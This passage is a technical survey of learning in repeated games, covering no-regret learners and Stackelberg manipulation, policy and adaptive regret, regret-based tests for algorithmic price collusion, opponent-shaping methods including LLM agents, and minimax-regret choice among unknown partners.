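*Playing Against No-Regret Players* (D'Andrea, 2022) uses two small games to show that an opponent facing several no-regret learners may not even get its Stackelberg value. In the first, one learner chooses Top or Bottom and the other chooses Left or Right. They earn 1 each at Top-Left or Bottom-Right, and nothing otherwise. The opponent is a third player with only one action, and it earns 1 at Bottom-Right and 0 at Top-Left. Its Stackelberg value is 1, because the definition assumes the learners play the equilibrium the opponent prefers. But if both learners start at Top-Left, they have no reason to leave, and the opponent gets 0 in every round.

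D'Andrea's second game shows that this can happen even without the optimistic definition. It changes the payoffs so that the third player gets 0 even when the learners play the Nash equilibrium that is worst for it. Two no-regret learners can still cycle through Top-Left, Bottom-Right and Bottom-Left, which give the third player 0, 0 and −1. Each learner averages 2/3 a round, and no fixed action would have given it more. The third player loses an average of 1/3 a round because the learners' actions are correlated in a way that no Nash equilibrium allows.

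D'Andrea proves that the opponent can still secure a weaker benchmark if the learners have vanishing internal regret, which is closely related to swap regret. The opponent does this by choosing the policy that gives it the highest payoff when the learners respond with the correlated equilibrium that is worst for the opponent.

### Opponents who do not know the learner's payoffs

The manipulation above required the opponent to know the learner's payoffs. *Learning to Steer Learners in Games* (Zhang, Ma and Mazumdar, 2025) proves that, in general, an opponent without this knowledge can't secure its Stackelberg value. The proof uses two games that differ only in the learner's payoffs. For any method the opponent might use, some no-regret algorithm for the learner keeps the opponent well below its Stackelberg value in one of the two games. An opponent that knew which game it was in could secure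 that value in either.

This protection is limited because the learner's algorithm in the proof depends on the opponent's method. The proof therefore does not provide one algorithm that defeats every opponent, and the algorithm it does provide may be unlike any in common use.

An opponent with some knowledge of the learner's update rule can often work out the payoffs. Suppose the learner has two actions and always shifts its policy towards whichever was better against the opponent's last policy. In the first game of this section, the opponent could play Up a quarter of the time and see the learner move towards Right, then three quarters of the time and see it move towards Left. Repeatedly halving the interval would locate the tipping point of one half to within 0.001 in about ten tests. The opponent would then commit to playing Up with a probability a safe distance from that point.

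Zhang and colleagues give another method for inferring the payoffs of a learner that uses mirror ascent, a family of gradient-based updates, with a known step size and distance measure. The opponent plays each of its actions many times and infers the payoffs from the changes in the learner's policy. If the updates are noisy, the opponent can still do this by averaging over more rounds. Both methods assume that the opponent sees the learner's action probabilities, though in most real games it would see only the actions.

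Steering the learner is also slow. If the learner's total regret grows with the square root of the number of rounds, the bound on the opponent's average shortfall shrinks only with the fourth root, because the opponent has to keep a safety margin. Halving that bound takes 16 times as many rounds. *Leveraging Machine-Learned Advice in Strategic Interactions with No-Regret Learners* (2026) studies whether machine-learned advice can help such an opponent find an approximate Stackelberg policy more efficiently.

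### Choosing an algorithm with the opponent in mind

If the opponent will adapt to the learner's algorithm, the learner can choose its algorithm with that in mind. In *Learning to Play Against Unknown Opponents*, Arunachaleswaran, Collina and Schneider (2025) have the learner commit to an algorithm first. The opponent, whose payoffs are drawn from a known distribution, then learns which algorithm it faces and plays the sequence of actions that maximises its own payoff.

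An algorithm's menu is the set of long-run patterns of joint play that an opponent can bring about. All no-swap-regret algorithms have the same menu, and every no-regret algorithm's menu contains those patterns and possibly others. The learner can use a linear program to choose one pattern for each type of opponent, so as to maximise its own expected payoff. Each pattern must leave the learner without external regret. It must also give the intended type of opponent at least its Stackelberg value, and at least the payoff it would get from any pattern meant for another type. The learner plays its part of the pattern as long as the opponent does, and switches to a no-swap-regret algorithm if the opponent deviates.

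Low swap regret is not the best choice in every game, even when there is only one possible opponent. In the three-action game above, suppose that in every ten rounds the players agree on Top-Left four times, Bottom-Right four times and Bottom-Mid twice. The opponent averages 0.4 and the learner averages 0.24. The learner has no external regret, because always playing Mid would have earned it 0.2 and any other fixed action less. If the learner had no swap regret, the opponent could average at most 0, and the learner would average at most 0.1 against an opponent that plays to get that 0. Both players do better because the learner tolerates some swap regret in the four rounds where it plays Right.

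Solving the linear program takes time polynomial in the size of the game and the number of opponent types. A learner that gives up the no-regret requirement may earn more, but a key step in finding the best algorithm then becomes NP-hard. An efficient method for large games with many opponent types therefore probably requires a different approach. Keeping the requirement also protects a learner whose assumptions about its opponents are wrong, because it still does about as well as any fixed action.

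### Regret as a test for collusion

Online sellers increasingly let algorithms set their prices, and in simulations some of these algorithms arrive at prices above the competitive level. Hartline reviews two explanations. Q-learning, a common reinforcement-learning algorithm, can learn to punish price cuts, as in tit-for-tat, when it remembers the previous round. Without memory, it can still end up with high prices because it makes statistical mistakes by treating a changing market as stable. Nobody programmed either kind of algorithm to collude, so inspecting the code would not reveal an intent to collude.

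*Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (Hartline, Long and Zhang, 2024) proposes detecting collusion by testing sales data for regret. If two sellers face the payoffs of the prisoner's dilemma and both cooperate by keeping prices high, each has a regret of 1 per round for not undercutting the other. Regret ignores the retaliation that a lower price might have provoked, so it can detect a high price that only the threat of retaliation sustains.

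Hartline's review concludes that regulators could define competitive behaviour as vanishing swap regret and require it of sellers. Any seller can meet this requirement without knowing what the others are doing, standard algorithms achieve it, and an auditor can check it from data alone. External regret would be a weaker test, because a seller could manipulate a mean-based rival into outcomes that are worse for consumers while the rival's external regret stayed low.

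To run the test, the auditor needs each price and the probability with which the algorithm chose it. The auditor uses these to estimate what other prices would have earned, with the same reweighting that bandit algorithms use. Since the seller's costs are usually private, the auditor favours the seller by assuming the cost at which the seller's regret is lowest.

This creates the main weakness that the test's designers report. A price that is too high for a low-cost seller may be right for a high-cost one. Using a Q-learning simulation in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined*, Hartline, Wang and Zhang (2025) found that a regulator who knows very little about a seller's costs may fail to detect prices above the competitive level. They suggest that the test may need to be combined with a "rule of reason", under which a court weighs the circumstances of each case.

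The test may also need a great deal of data. In the original version, the number of rounds that guarantees a reliable result is proportional to

(k × highest price / (α × r))²

where k is the number of price levels, α is the smallest probability with which the algorithm tries any price, and r is the regret the regulator will tolerate. With 10 price levels up to 1, a smallest probability of 1% and a tolerated regret of 0.05, this comes to 400 million, before a constant and a logarithmic factor. It is an upper bound, and the real requirement may be far lower, but Hartline, Wang and Zhang list improving it as an open problem. Their refined test no longer requires sellers to try every price, which had forced them to post prices they knew to be bad. Sellers still have to record their price probabilities.

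A seller that fails the regret test is not necessarily colluding. Collusion law currently focuses on explicit agreements, and a seller may have high regret because its algorithm is bad. Hartline notes that a seller that deliberately leads the market to higher prices looks the same in the data as one that posts a high price out of ignorance. Both would fail the test, because it measures whether a seller is competing. That may be reason enough for a regulator to act, but a rule based on the test would be broader than a ban on collusion.

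## Benchmarks that ignore how others will react

External regret holds the co-players' past actions fixed, even those that were reactions to the learner. It therefore favours actions that increase immediate reward, even if they reduce later reward by more.

### A hundred rounds against tit-for-tat

Suppose a learner plays 100 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma from the first section against an opponent who plays tit-for-tat. Both players get 4 if they cooperate and 1 if they defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0.

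| Learner's policy | Payoff | External regret | Shortfall from the best fixed action if tit-for-tat reacts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 400 | 100 | 0 |
| Always defect | 104 | 0 | 296 |
| Cooperate for 99 rounds, then defect | 401 | 99 | −1 |

The learner that always defects earns 5 in the first round and 1 in each of the other 99. The opponent defected in those 99 rounds, so cooperating in them would have earned nothing, and external regret is zero. But the opponent defected only because the learner did, and always cooperating would have earned 400.

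The learner that always cooperates has an external regret of 100, because defecting against 100 cooperative actions would have earned 500. Nobody can earn 500 against tit-for-tat, however. The learner's total is always

100 + 4 × (rounds in which the opponent cooperates) − (rounds in which the learner cooperates)

so cooperating in any round but the last costs the learner 1 and brings back 4 in the next round. External regret includes the cost but not the return. The most that any policy can earn is 401, by defecting only in the last round, when the opponent has no time left to retaliate.

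Every no-regret learner makes this mistake. Its external regret in this game equals the number of rounds in which it cooperates. Over 10,000 rounds, exponential weights has a regret bound of about 833, so it cooperates in at most about 833 rounds on average and earns at most about 1.25 a round against tit-for-tat. *New Criteria and a New Algorithm for Learning in Multi-Agent Systems* (Powers and Shoham, 2004) raised this objection to no-regret learning and traced the problem to the theory's origin in games with large populations, where one player's actions hardly affect what the others do later.

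### Policy regret

Policy regret lets the opponent react to the comparator. Write uₜ(a₁, …, aₜ) for the learner's payoff in round t after it has taken actions a₁ to aₜ, so that the function already includes the opponent's reactions. Arora, Dinitz and colleagues (2018), in *Policy Regret in Repeated Games*, compare two measures:

external regret = [max over a of Σₜ uₜ(a₁, …, aₜ₋₁, a)] − Σₜ uₜ(a₁, …, aₜ)

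policy regret = [max over a of Σₜ uₜ(a, …, a)] − Σₜ uₜ(a₁, …, aₜ)

External regret replaces the action in each round but keeps the learner's actual history before it, while policy regret replaces the history too. The learner that always defects against tit-for-tat has a policy regret of 400 − 104 = 296.

A learner can keep policy regret low if the opponent's behaviour depends only on the learner's last m actions. The learner divides the game into blocks longer than m and repeats one action throughout each block. After the first m rounds of a block, the opponent is reacting only to that action, so the block shows roughly what the action would earn if the learner always played it. An ordinary no-regret algorithm can then choose the action for each block, though it learns more slowly because there are fewer blocks than rounds. If the opponent's memory is unlimited, this approach fails, and some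 opponents cause every algorithm's policy regret to grow in proportion to the number of rounds.

Arora and colleagues prove that low policy regret and low external regret can be incompatible, even though policy regret looks like the stricter measure. In a small version of the game from their proof, the learner chooses A or B each round. After two As in a row, the payoff is 1/2 for choosing A again and 1 for choosing B. In every other case the payoff is 0.

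Always playing A earns 1/2 a round, the highest possible long-run average. But with the history held fixed, B would have earned 1 in each of those rounds, so external regret is 1/2 a round. To keep external regret low, the learner has to play B almost every time it has just played two As. It must then play two more As before it can earn anything again, so it averages at most 1/3 a round. Its policy regret is then at least 1/6 a round, so no way of playing keeps both regrets low.

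Arora and colleagues argue that this conflict may not arise when the opponent pursues its own payoff. They prove that if both players use stable no-regret algorithms, both also have vanishing policy regret. An algorithm is stable if, on average over the game, changing the other player's last m actions would barely change the algorithm's action probabilities. Exponential weights is stable because its probabilities depend on totals from the whole game, which a few rounds hardly affect. Tit-for-tat is not stable because changing the other player's last action reverses tit-for-tat's next one.

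The two measures agree in this case because a stable opponent barely reacts within m rounds. The opponent may still react a great deal over thousands of rounds, but this version of policy regret doesn't count that reaction because it replaces only the last m actions before each round. For example, if both players use exponential weights in the first game of the previous section, they settle on Up and Left. The player choosing between Up and Down then earns 2 a round, when always playing Down would have earned it nearly 3. Its policy regret is still close to zero, because m rounds of Down are too few to move the other player to Right, and Down earns only 1 a round against Left.

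When both players have low policy regret, their play approaches what Arora and colleagues call a policy equilibrium. This is a probability distribution over pairs of reaction rules, one for each player, whereas other kinds of equilibrium describe only how often players take each combination of actions. If players remember one round, a reaction rule gives a player's next action for each possible last action of the other player. The players are in equilibrium if neither could gain by switching permanently to one fixed action, after accounting for the other's reaction.

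If both players use tit-for-tat and start by cooperating, each earns 4, and a player who switched to permanent defection would soon be earning 1. Mutual cooperation is therefore a policy equilibrium, though not a coarse correlated equilibrium. But every coarse correlated equilibrium is also a policy equilibrium, including mutual defection, so low policy regret allows cooperation without making it more likely than defection.

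### Why no learner can cooperate with every partner

Loftin and Oliehoek (2022), in *On the Impossibility of Learning to Cooperate with Adaptive Partner Strategies*, ask whether one algorithm could do well with every adaptive partner. They measure performance by adaptive regret, which is the long-run average payoff the learner would have received by following the best of a given set of policies from the start with the same partner, minus the long-run average payoff it does receive.

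A learner facing unforgiving partners cannot guarantee that its adaptive regret will approach zero. Suppose one partner rewards the learner with 2 a round as long as it always plays A, and another does the same as long as it always plays B. After one wrong action, either partner switches permanently to an action that gives the learner 1 a round. A learner that does not know which partner it has can do no better than toss a coin before the first round, so it averages 1.5 a round and has an adaptive regret of 0.5.

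Loftin and Oliehoek therefore consider only partners that forgive, and prove that low adaptive regret is still impossible. The argument has four premises:

1. Whatever the learner has done so far, if it commits to one action from now on, its long-run average will be the same as if it had played that action from the start. They call such a partner open-ended.
2. There is no limit on how long the partner may take to respond to this commitment.
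3. We may choose the partner after seeing the learner's algorithm.
4. In any run, the learner either settles on one action eventually or keeps changing forever.

In the game, the learner and its partner each pick one of N = 10 actions. The learner gets 1 if the actions match and 0 if they do not.

Suppose the learner always settles eventually. With a partner that picks at random every round, it will almost certainly have settled by some round, say the 1,000th. There must be an action, say action 7, on which it settles at most a tenth of the time. Now suppose its partner instead picks at random for 1,000 rounds and afterwards plays 7 whenever the learner has just played 7. Always playing 7 would earn 1 a round in the long run. But if the learner has settled on any other action, it keeps seeing random play, never discovers this, and averages 0.1. Including the runs in which it settles on 7,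 its expected average is at most about 0.2, so its adaptive regret is at least about 0.8.

Suppose instead that the learner never settles on an action. We can then work out how long it is likely to stay with its current one. The partner plays at random until the learner has almost certainly moved on, and would start matching only after that. Committing to any action would therefore eventually earn 1 a round, but the learner nearly always leaves too early, sees only random play and averages about 0.1. Testing each action for longer does not help, because the partner then delays for longer too.

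A learner could also decide at random whether to settle. By combining the two kinds of partner, Loftin and Oliehoek show that for every algorithm there is an open-ended partner with which

adaptive regret ≥ ½ × ((N − 2)/N − δ)²

where δ can be as small as we like. With 10 actions this is about 0.32, and it approaches 0.5 as the number of actions grows.

Premise 3 is the least realistic. The partner in the proof is built around one learner's algorithm and has no goal of its own. A partner that wanted to match would have no reason to wait until the learner had gone. The partner may even be impossible to program when the learner decides at random whether to settle. Loftin and Oliehoek leave open whether some algorithm could succeed with every open-ended partner that a computer could run.

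Premise 2 is harder to dismiss. A partner using fictitious play responds to the average of the learner's past actions, so if the learner has spent 1,000 rounds on one action, the partner needs more than 1,000 rounds to follow a switch to another. Fictitious play is a natural way to learn, and a fixed limit on response times would exclude it.

### Choosing which partners to handle

Researchers usually respond by limiting which partners an algorithm is meant to handle. Older algorithms achieve zero adaptive regret when there is a fixed limit on how long the partner takes to respond. Loftin and Oliehoek would rather restrict the partner's reasons for adapting, and suggest assuming that it uses the simplest policy that is a best response to its beliefs about the learner. A partner that is certain the learner will always play A would not threaten to punish B, because the threat would only make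 its policy more complex. If it thinks A and B are equally likely, adapting makes sense. Loftin and Oliehoek do not offer an algorithm for such partners.

Powers and Shoham had already made the choice of opponents an explicit part of the problem in 2004. Their criteria for a learning algorithm are:

- Targeted optimality: against opponents from a chosen class, it earns nearly as much as a best response.
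- Compatibility: against a copy of itself, it earns nearly as much as in some Nash equilibrium that no other equilibrium improves on for both players.
- Safety: against anyone else, it earns at least nearly the amount a player can guarantee in a single round.

The algorithm must meet these criteria with high probability within a reasonable number of rounds.

Powers and Shoham give an algorithm for stationary opponents, which use the same action probabilities every round whatever has happened. The algorithm starts with the policy that has the highest payoff against an opponent that best-responds to it. If the opponent's behaviour stays constant, the algorithm switches to a best response. Otherwise, it keeps the opening policy while its payoff is high, and best-responds to the opponent's recent play if it is not. It switches to the safest policy whenever its average payoff drops too low. Halving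 the shortfall it tolerates takes eight times as many rounds. In a tournament over a large collection of games, it scored higher than six other learning algorithms and four fixed policies against every opponent except itself.

Tit-for-tat is not stationary, so these criteria require only safety against it. In the prisoner's dilemma, the opening policy, the best response and the safest policy are all to defect, apart from a small tolerance. The algorithm would therefore earn a payoff of about 1 per round against tit-for-tat and still meet all three criteria. Powers and Shoham hoped to extend the targeted class to opponents with conditional strategies, which would fix this.

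### Repeated Policy Regret

Liu, Ozdaglar and colleagues (2026) use a stronger comparator in *Regret Minimization with Adaptive Opponents in Repeated Games*. In Repeated Policy Regret (RP-Regret), the comparator can follow a different policy in every round, and each policy can depend on everything that has happened so far. The opponents keep the same policies, so their actions can change in response to the comparator's. If two tit-for-tat players cooperate for 100 rounds, each earns 400 and has an RP-Regret of 1, because the best comparator defects only in the last round and earns 401. After a million rounds, RP-Regret would still be 1, while external regret would be a million.

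With no restrictions, this comparator is too strong for any learner to match. Suppose the learner must guess which side of a coin the opponent chose. An opponent who always picks the side the learner is less likely to guess makes the learner wrong at least half the time, while a comparator that can change policy every round could guess every coin correctly. Liu and colleagues prove that the comparator's policy must therefore change slowly. Its memory must also be imperfect, because with perfect memory even an unchanging policy could count the rounds and look up the right guess for each one.

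Low RP-Regret also requires limits on the opponent's memory. Liu and colleagues describe an opponent that either cooperates or defects for the rest of the game, depending on the learner's first action. It chooses permanent defection if the learner takes the first action it was more likely to take. Restricting the opponent's memory to the last few rounds does not solve this, because the opponent can preserve its decision by repeating its own last action.

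Liu and colleagues therefore require the influence of older rounds to fade. If two histories agree in the last L rounds, the probability of any action after one of them must be at least (1 − γ^(L+1)) times its probability after the other, where γ is a constant below 1. With L = 0, this applies to every pair of histories, so no action can be certain after one history and impossible after another. The requirement therefore excludes exact tit-for-tat, the example that motivates the definition.

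The paper gives three ways to minimise RP-Regret. This is difficult because the payoff in each round depends on the product of several earlier policies. The problem is therefore not convex, and ordinary gradient methods are not guaranteed to find the best solution.

One method assumes access to an oracle that can solve such problems. The method needs little beyond the necessary conditions, but it may be impossible to build the oracle.

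A method that needs less computation minimises a surrogate that sums the effects of changing the learner's policy in one round at a time. The surrogate is linear in each round's policy, so gradient descent works. However, the method's guarantee requires γ to be at most 1/8 in a two-player game. Among opponents that react only to the learner's last action, the most reactive one this allows cooperates about 53% of the time after the learner cooperates and 47% after it defects. Against this opponent in the prisoner's dilemma above, an extra cooperation lowers the learner's payoff by 1 and then raises it by only about 0.3 through the opponent's response, so the best policy is to defect. The guarantee therefore covers only opponents that react too weakly to make cooperation worthwhile in this game.

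The remaining method treats the last M rounds as the state of a larger game and chooses how often each combination of state and actions should occur. The average payoff is linear in these frequencies. This method requires the opponents to change their policies slowly, but it lets them react strongly. Players may remember only M rounds and must give every action some minimum probability, so a player who copies the learner 95% of the time and acts at random otherwise would qualify. Two players with two actions each produce 4^M states, or 64 for a memory of three rounds and about a million for ten.

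Both methods also use the opponents' complete policies after each round, including what the opponents would have done after histories that never occurred. A learner can see these policies in a simulation where it has access to the other agents' code, but rarely elsewhere.

Liu and colleagues tested the surrogate method in Stag Hunt. Two players who both hunt the stag get 1 each, and two who both hunt hares get 0.5 each. If they choose differently, the hare hunter gets 0.8 and the stag hunter gets 0.1. Both matching outcomes are equilibria, but in a single round, hunting the stag is the better choice only if the other player does so with probability above 2/3. Learners that ignore reactions therefore often end up hunting hares. In 10,000 runs from random starting policies, with memories of one, two or three rounds, players who both minimised the surrogate reached the stag equilibrium more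 often.

There is some evidence that taking reactions into account helps players find better equilibria, but it comes from one small game in which both players used the same method. If all players have low RP-Regret, repeating their whole sequence of policies gives an approximate equilibrium of the infinitely repeated game. Such a game usually has many equilibria, some with low payoffs. Liu and colleagues have not proved that minimising RP-Regret selects the better ones, and they leave that question to future work.

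### Learning how an opponent reacts from partial observations

A learner often sees neither the opponent's policy nor the full state of the game. *Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games* (Arora, 2026) studies games played in episodes of H steps, in which each player receives only partial observations. The opponent chooses its policy for each episode based on the learner's policies in the last m episodes. Policy regret compares the learner's payoff with what the best fixed policy would earn once the opponent had fully adjusted to that policy.

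Two assumptions make this learnable. The opponent's reaction must vary smoothly with the learner's policy, so a tiny change in the policy cannot provoke a completely different response. Short sequences of observations must also be enough to distinguish possible versions of the game from one another.

The algorithm keeps a set of models of the game and the opponent that fit the data so far. It picks the policy and the model that together promise the highest payoff, and then:

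1. It plays the policy for m − 1 episodes and discards the data, because the opponent is still reacting to earlier policies.
2. It keeps playing the same policy and records the results.
3. It stops when the data contradict the chosen model, or after a maximum number of episodes that doubles each time, and then chooses again.

The early stop is necessary because an optimistic choice may be badly wrong. Without it, the learner could spend a fixed fraction of the whole run on one poor policy.

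Arora proves that policy regret grows with the square root of the number of episodes T, ignoring logarithmic factors, and that no algorithm can improve on this. In the game used to prove the lower bound, the opponent has only one action and never reacts. The square-root growth therefore comes from having to learn an unknown game, and an opponent's reactions need not make regret grow faster. Earlier work found that regret must grow at least as fast as T^(2/3) in bandit problems that penalize the learner for switching actions. Regret can grow more slowly in Arora's setting because the rules of the game and the opponent's way of reacting stay the same throughout.

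However, the bound has large constants and grows with the square root of d, a measure of how complex the possible games are. For example, a game might have 10 steps, 10 hidden states, and 3 actions and 5 possible observations for each player. If two observations in a row are enough to tell models apart, Arora's estimate of d is about 5.6 million, before logarithmic factors. The bound is no better than the largest possible regret until the learner has played more than about that many episodes.

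### Training against a model of the response

Deep-learning researchers have approached the same problem through opponent shaping, which means training an agent to influence how its opponents learn. The best-known method is Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness (LOLA), which Jakob Foerster and colleagues published in 2018. A LOLA agent improves its payoff against the policy its opponent will have after one more gradient step, rather than against the opponent's current policy. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, two LOLA agents learn tit-for-tat. Agents trained with a later version, POLA, also cooperate in the Coin Game, where two players move around a grid and can collect their own coins or each other's.

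An agent that looks only a few steps ahead is vulnerable to opponents that learn for longer. In *Best Response Shaping*, Aghajohari, Cooijmans and colleagues (2024) froze trained POLA agents and used Monte Carlo tree search to look for the best response to them. The tree-search opponent did not fully cooperate, and it received a higher return than it would have from full cooperation.

In their own method, Aghajohari and colleagues train the agent against a "detective", a network that approximates the best response to the policy it faces. Before each move, the detective simulates how the agent would respond to each move the detective could make. The detective is trained against many past versions of the agent, with noise added to widen the range of policies it meets. The agent then follows the gradient of its own payoff, including the part that comes from changing the detective's behaviour.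 They report that the best response to the resulting agent in the Coin Game is full cooperation.

An agent trained this way maximises its Stackelberg value, which can lead to extortion rather than fair cooperation. Suppose a player in the prisoner's dilemma always defects after the other player defects, but only sometimes cooperates after the other cooperates. The table gives the long-run average payoffs.

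| Chance of returning cooperation | This player earns, if the other always cooperates | The other earns by always cooperating | The other earns by always defecting | Two copies of this player earn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 4.0 | 4.0 | 1.0 | 4.0 each |
| 70% | 4.3 | 2.8 | 1.0 | 1.0 each |
| 30% | 4.7 | 1.2 | 1.0 | 1.0 each |

Cooperating is the other player's best response in every row, and remains so as long as the chance is above 25%. An agent that maximizes only its payoff against a best-responding opponent would therefore set the chance as close to 25% as it could. Two such agents would end up defecting against each other. An opponent's full cooperation also doesn't show that an agent is fair, because full cooperation is the best response to the extortionate policies too.

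Aghajohari and colleagues noticed this tendency. They write that agents trained against rational opponents come to rely on the opponent tolerating some defection, and may not learn to cooperate with copies of themselves. They therefore also train the agent against such copies. They prove that in a symmetric game this is equivalent to having the two players share their rewards. The resulting cooperation comes partly from this added training, not only from anticipating the best response.

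Other methods don't use a model of the opponent's learning. *Model-Free Opponent Shaping* (2022) introduced M-FOS, which trains an agent to maximise its total payoff over many episodes, with the opponent learning between them. The agent can therefore accept early losses to influence what the opponent learns. The paper points out that a learning agent still does best to cooperate with an extortioner, even though the extortioner gains more. Shaper, a simpler version in *Scaling Opponent Shaping to High Dimensional Games* (2023), also learned extortion-like policies in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, often defecting while its opponent cooperated.

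Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, applied the idea to language models. Their agents were copies of Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from 2024, which chose each action by producing a single word or letter. The opponent updated after every 20-round episode, while the shaping agent updated only after five episodes and had a running count of the outcomes so far in its prompt. In the prisoner's dilemma, two ordinary learners ended up defecting, and each received a payoff of 1 per round. A shaping agent learned to exploit an ordinary learner in that game, in Chicken and in the zero-sum game of matching pennies. In Stag Hunt and a cooperative version of the prisoner's dilemma, shaping helped both agents coordinate better and get higher payoffs. The method was the same in all these games, so whether shaping helped or harmed the opponent depended on the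 payoffs.

| Method | What it assumes about the opponent | Behaviour reported |
|---|---|---|
| LOLA | Takes one gradient step, by a known rule | Tit-for-tat between two such agents |
| POLA | Takes a few steps, by a known rule | Cooperation, but a best-responding opponent can exploit it |
| Best Response Shaping | Best-responds to the agent's policy | Cooperation, with extra training against copies |
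| M-FOS and Shaper | Keeps learning between episodes, by any rule | Extortion in the prisoner's dilemma |
| Shaping with language models | Keeps learning between episodes, by any rule | Exploitation or coordination, depending on the game |

Minimising policy regret does not protect a learner from extortion. Against the 30% player in the earlier table, always cooperating earns 1.2 and always defecting earns 1, so the learner cooperates and the extortioner gets 4.7. A learner that minimises external regret ignores how the other player reacts, so it defects almost always. This limits the extortioner to about 1, but the learner also defects against tit-for-tat. To refuse the 30% player and still cooperate with tit-for-tat, a learner would have to consider whether its refusal could lead the other player to offer better terms. Policy regret does not account for this possibility because it treats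 the opponent's way of reacting as fixed.

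## Worst-case regret or worst-case payoff across unknown partners

In ad hoc teamwork, the learner meets partners it never trained with, and the designer can only guess what kinds they will be. In Wang and colleagues' formal version, the learner trains with one group of partners, and its score is its average return with another group that the designer can't see during training. They assume that the unseen partners are competent, meaning that each earns at least some minimum return when paired with its own best response.

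A partner may react to what the learner does, but its policy is fixed, so there is a well-defined best response to it. Cooperative regret is the return the team loses because the learner does not play that best response.

A learner that had zero cooperative regret with every partner would be the best choice for any mix of partners. Usually no such learner exists, so the designer has to decide which partners matter most.

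### Three ways to choose

Suppose a learner can follow policy P, Q or R and may meet any of four partners. Partner 4 plays so badly that no policy can earn more than 1 with it.

| Policy | Partner 1 | Partner 2 | Partner 3 | Partner 4 | Average payoff | Lowest payoff | Largest gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 10 | 10 | 2 | 0 | 5.5 | 0 | 7 |
| Q | 3 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 2.5 | 1 | 7 |
| R | 6 | 6 | 9 | 0 | 5.25 | 0 | 4 |

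Maximising the average payoff leads to P, but it requires an assumption about how common each kind of partner is. The table gives them equal weight. Maximising the lowest payoff leads to Q, and minimax regret, which minimises the largest gap to the best response, leads to R. Neither requires that assumption. Whatever the true mix of partners, R averages at most 4 less than the best responses would, while P and Q may fall short by as much as 7.

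Q is a strange choice because it scores 3 points lower than R with each of partners 1 and 2 and 6 points lower with partner 3, but only 1 point higher with partner 4. Every policy does worst with partner 4, so worst-case payoff depends only on the score with that partner. The gap with partner 4 can never exceed 1, so it does not affect minimax regret here. If no policy could earn anything with partner 4, the gap there would always be 0, while the lowest payoff would be 0 for all three policies, so worst-case payoff could not distinguish between them.

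Anderson and Zachary (2022), in *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty*, make the same case for infrastructure planning, where possible futures take the place of partners. They compared the two rules on random problems with three options, two equally likely futures, and costs drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The average cost was 0.343 when they minimised the worst-case cost and 0.329 when they minimised the largest regret. Minimax regret ignores the probabilities, but its result was close to the 0.325 they would get by always picking the option with the lowest average cost across the two futures.

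A supporter of worst-case payoff can reply that a decision-maker using the rule may ignore partner 4. John Milnor gave a set of axioms for the rule in 1954. Puppe and Schlag (2006) show that if some states always give lower payoffs than all the others, a decision-maker can ignore those states and still satisfy the axioms. Partner 4 is such a state, and without it the worst-case payoff rule also selects R.

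Designers can also exclude hopeless partners in advance. A competence threshold of 2 would remove partner 4. Villin and colleagues use a weaker condition, which requires only that at least two policies earn different payoffs with each partner. Partner 4 meets this condition and still causes the worst-case payoff rule to select Q. How much regret helps therefore depends on how well the designer has filtered the partners. Both rules still depend on which partners are included. Without partner 3, for example, minimax regret would select P instead of R.

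### When no policy suits every partner

In the two-object task from the first section, one possible partner always takes the first object and another always takes the second, and the team earns 1 only if the learner takes the other object. If the learner takes the second object with probability q, its gaps with these partners are 1 − q and q. The larger gap is smallest when q is 1/2, so the lowest achievable worst-case gap is 1/2.

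Maximising the worst-case payoff also gives q = 1/2. A best response earns 1 with either partner, so regret is 1 minus the payoff. The two rules can give different answers only if best responses earn different amounts with different partners. If the partners are equally common, the average payoff is 1/2 for any q, so maximising it gives no reason to randomise.

If the same two agents repeated the task ten times, the learner could see what its partner took in the first round and succeed in the other nine. Its expected total gap would still be one half, but out of 10 points instead of 1.

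### How an unwanted option changes the choice

Suppose the learner must pick one policy without randomising. At first it can choose only A or B, and later it can also choose C.

| Policy | Payoffs with partners 1 and 2 | Gaps without C | Gaps with C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8, 2 | 0, 2 | 0, 5 |
| B | 5, 4 | 3, 0 | 3, 3 |
| C | 1, 7 | | 7, 0 |

Without C, minimax regret selects A, whose largest gap is 2. Adding C raises the best payoff with partner 2 from 4 to 7, which increases A's largest gap to 5. Minimax regret then selects B, even though the payoffs of A and B have not changed. Worst-case payoff selects B with or without C.

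Minimax regret therefore violates the independence of irrelevant alternatives, the principle that a new option should change a decision only if the decision-maker picks that option. Removing an option can also change preferences among those that remain. *Choice Structures in Games* (2023) gives an example in which a regret minimiser is indifferent between three of her four actions, but prefers one of them to another once the third is removed, so no fixed ranking of the actions can describe her choices.

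Pairwise comparisons under minimax regret can form a cycle. Suppose F earns 0, 1 and 3 with three partners, G earns 1, 3 and 0, and H earns 3, 0 and 1. Minimax regret prefers F to G, G to H, and H to F, because in each pair the preferred option has a largest regret of 2 and the other has 3. Anderson and Zachary also warn that when a planner chooses between projects from several firms, the firms may be able to game the decision.

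One reply is that C is relevant because it shows how much payoff A gives up with partner 2. The economist Jörg Stoye derived minimax regret from axioms that include a weaker form of independence, which *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions* (2026) also adopts. Under this weaker form, a new option can't change the choice between existing ones if, in every state, some existing option is at least as good. For example, adding a policy that earned 7 and 3 would not change the choice of A over B. *Maximin Safety* (2015) notes that minimax regret is therefore immune to the decoy effect, in which an inferior option makes a similar but better one look more attractive. To manipulate the planner's choice, a firm would need to propose a project that was the best in at least one future.

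Nehring (2009), in *Coping Rationally with Ambiguity*, goes further and argues that a robust choice ought to depend on the options available. In his example, Blaise chooses between a secular life and one of many faiths. The right faith is worth 9, a wrong one −11, and any faith −1 if there is no god. A secular life is worth −10 if some god exists and 0 if none does. If only one faith is available, the largest regret is 1 for joining it and 19 for a secular life, so minimax regret favours the faith. If several are available, the largest regret is 20 for each faith and still 19 for a secular life, so minimax regret favours the secular life. Nehring defends a different rule, but he also recommends the secular life when there are many faiths, because Blaise has no good reason to choose one faith over another.

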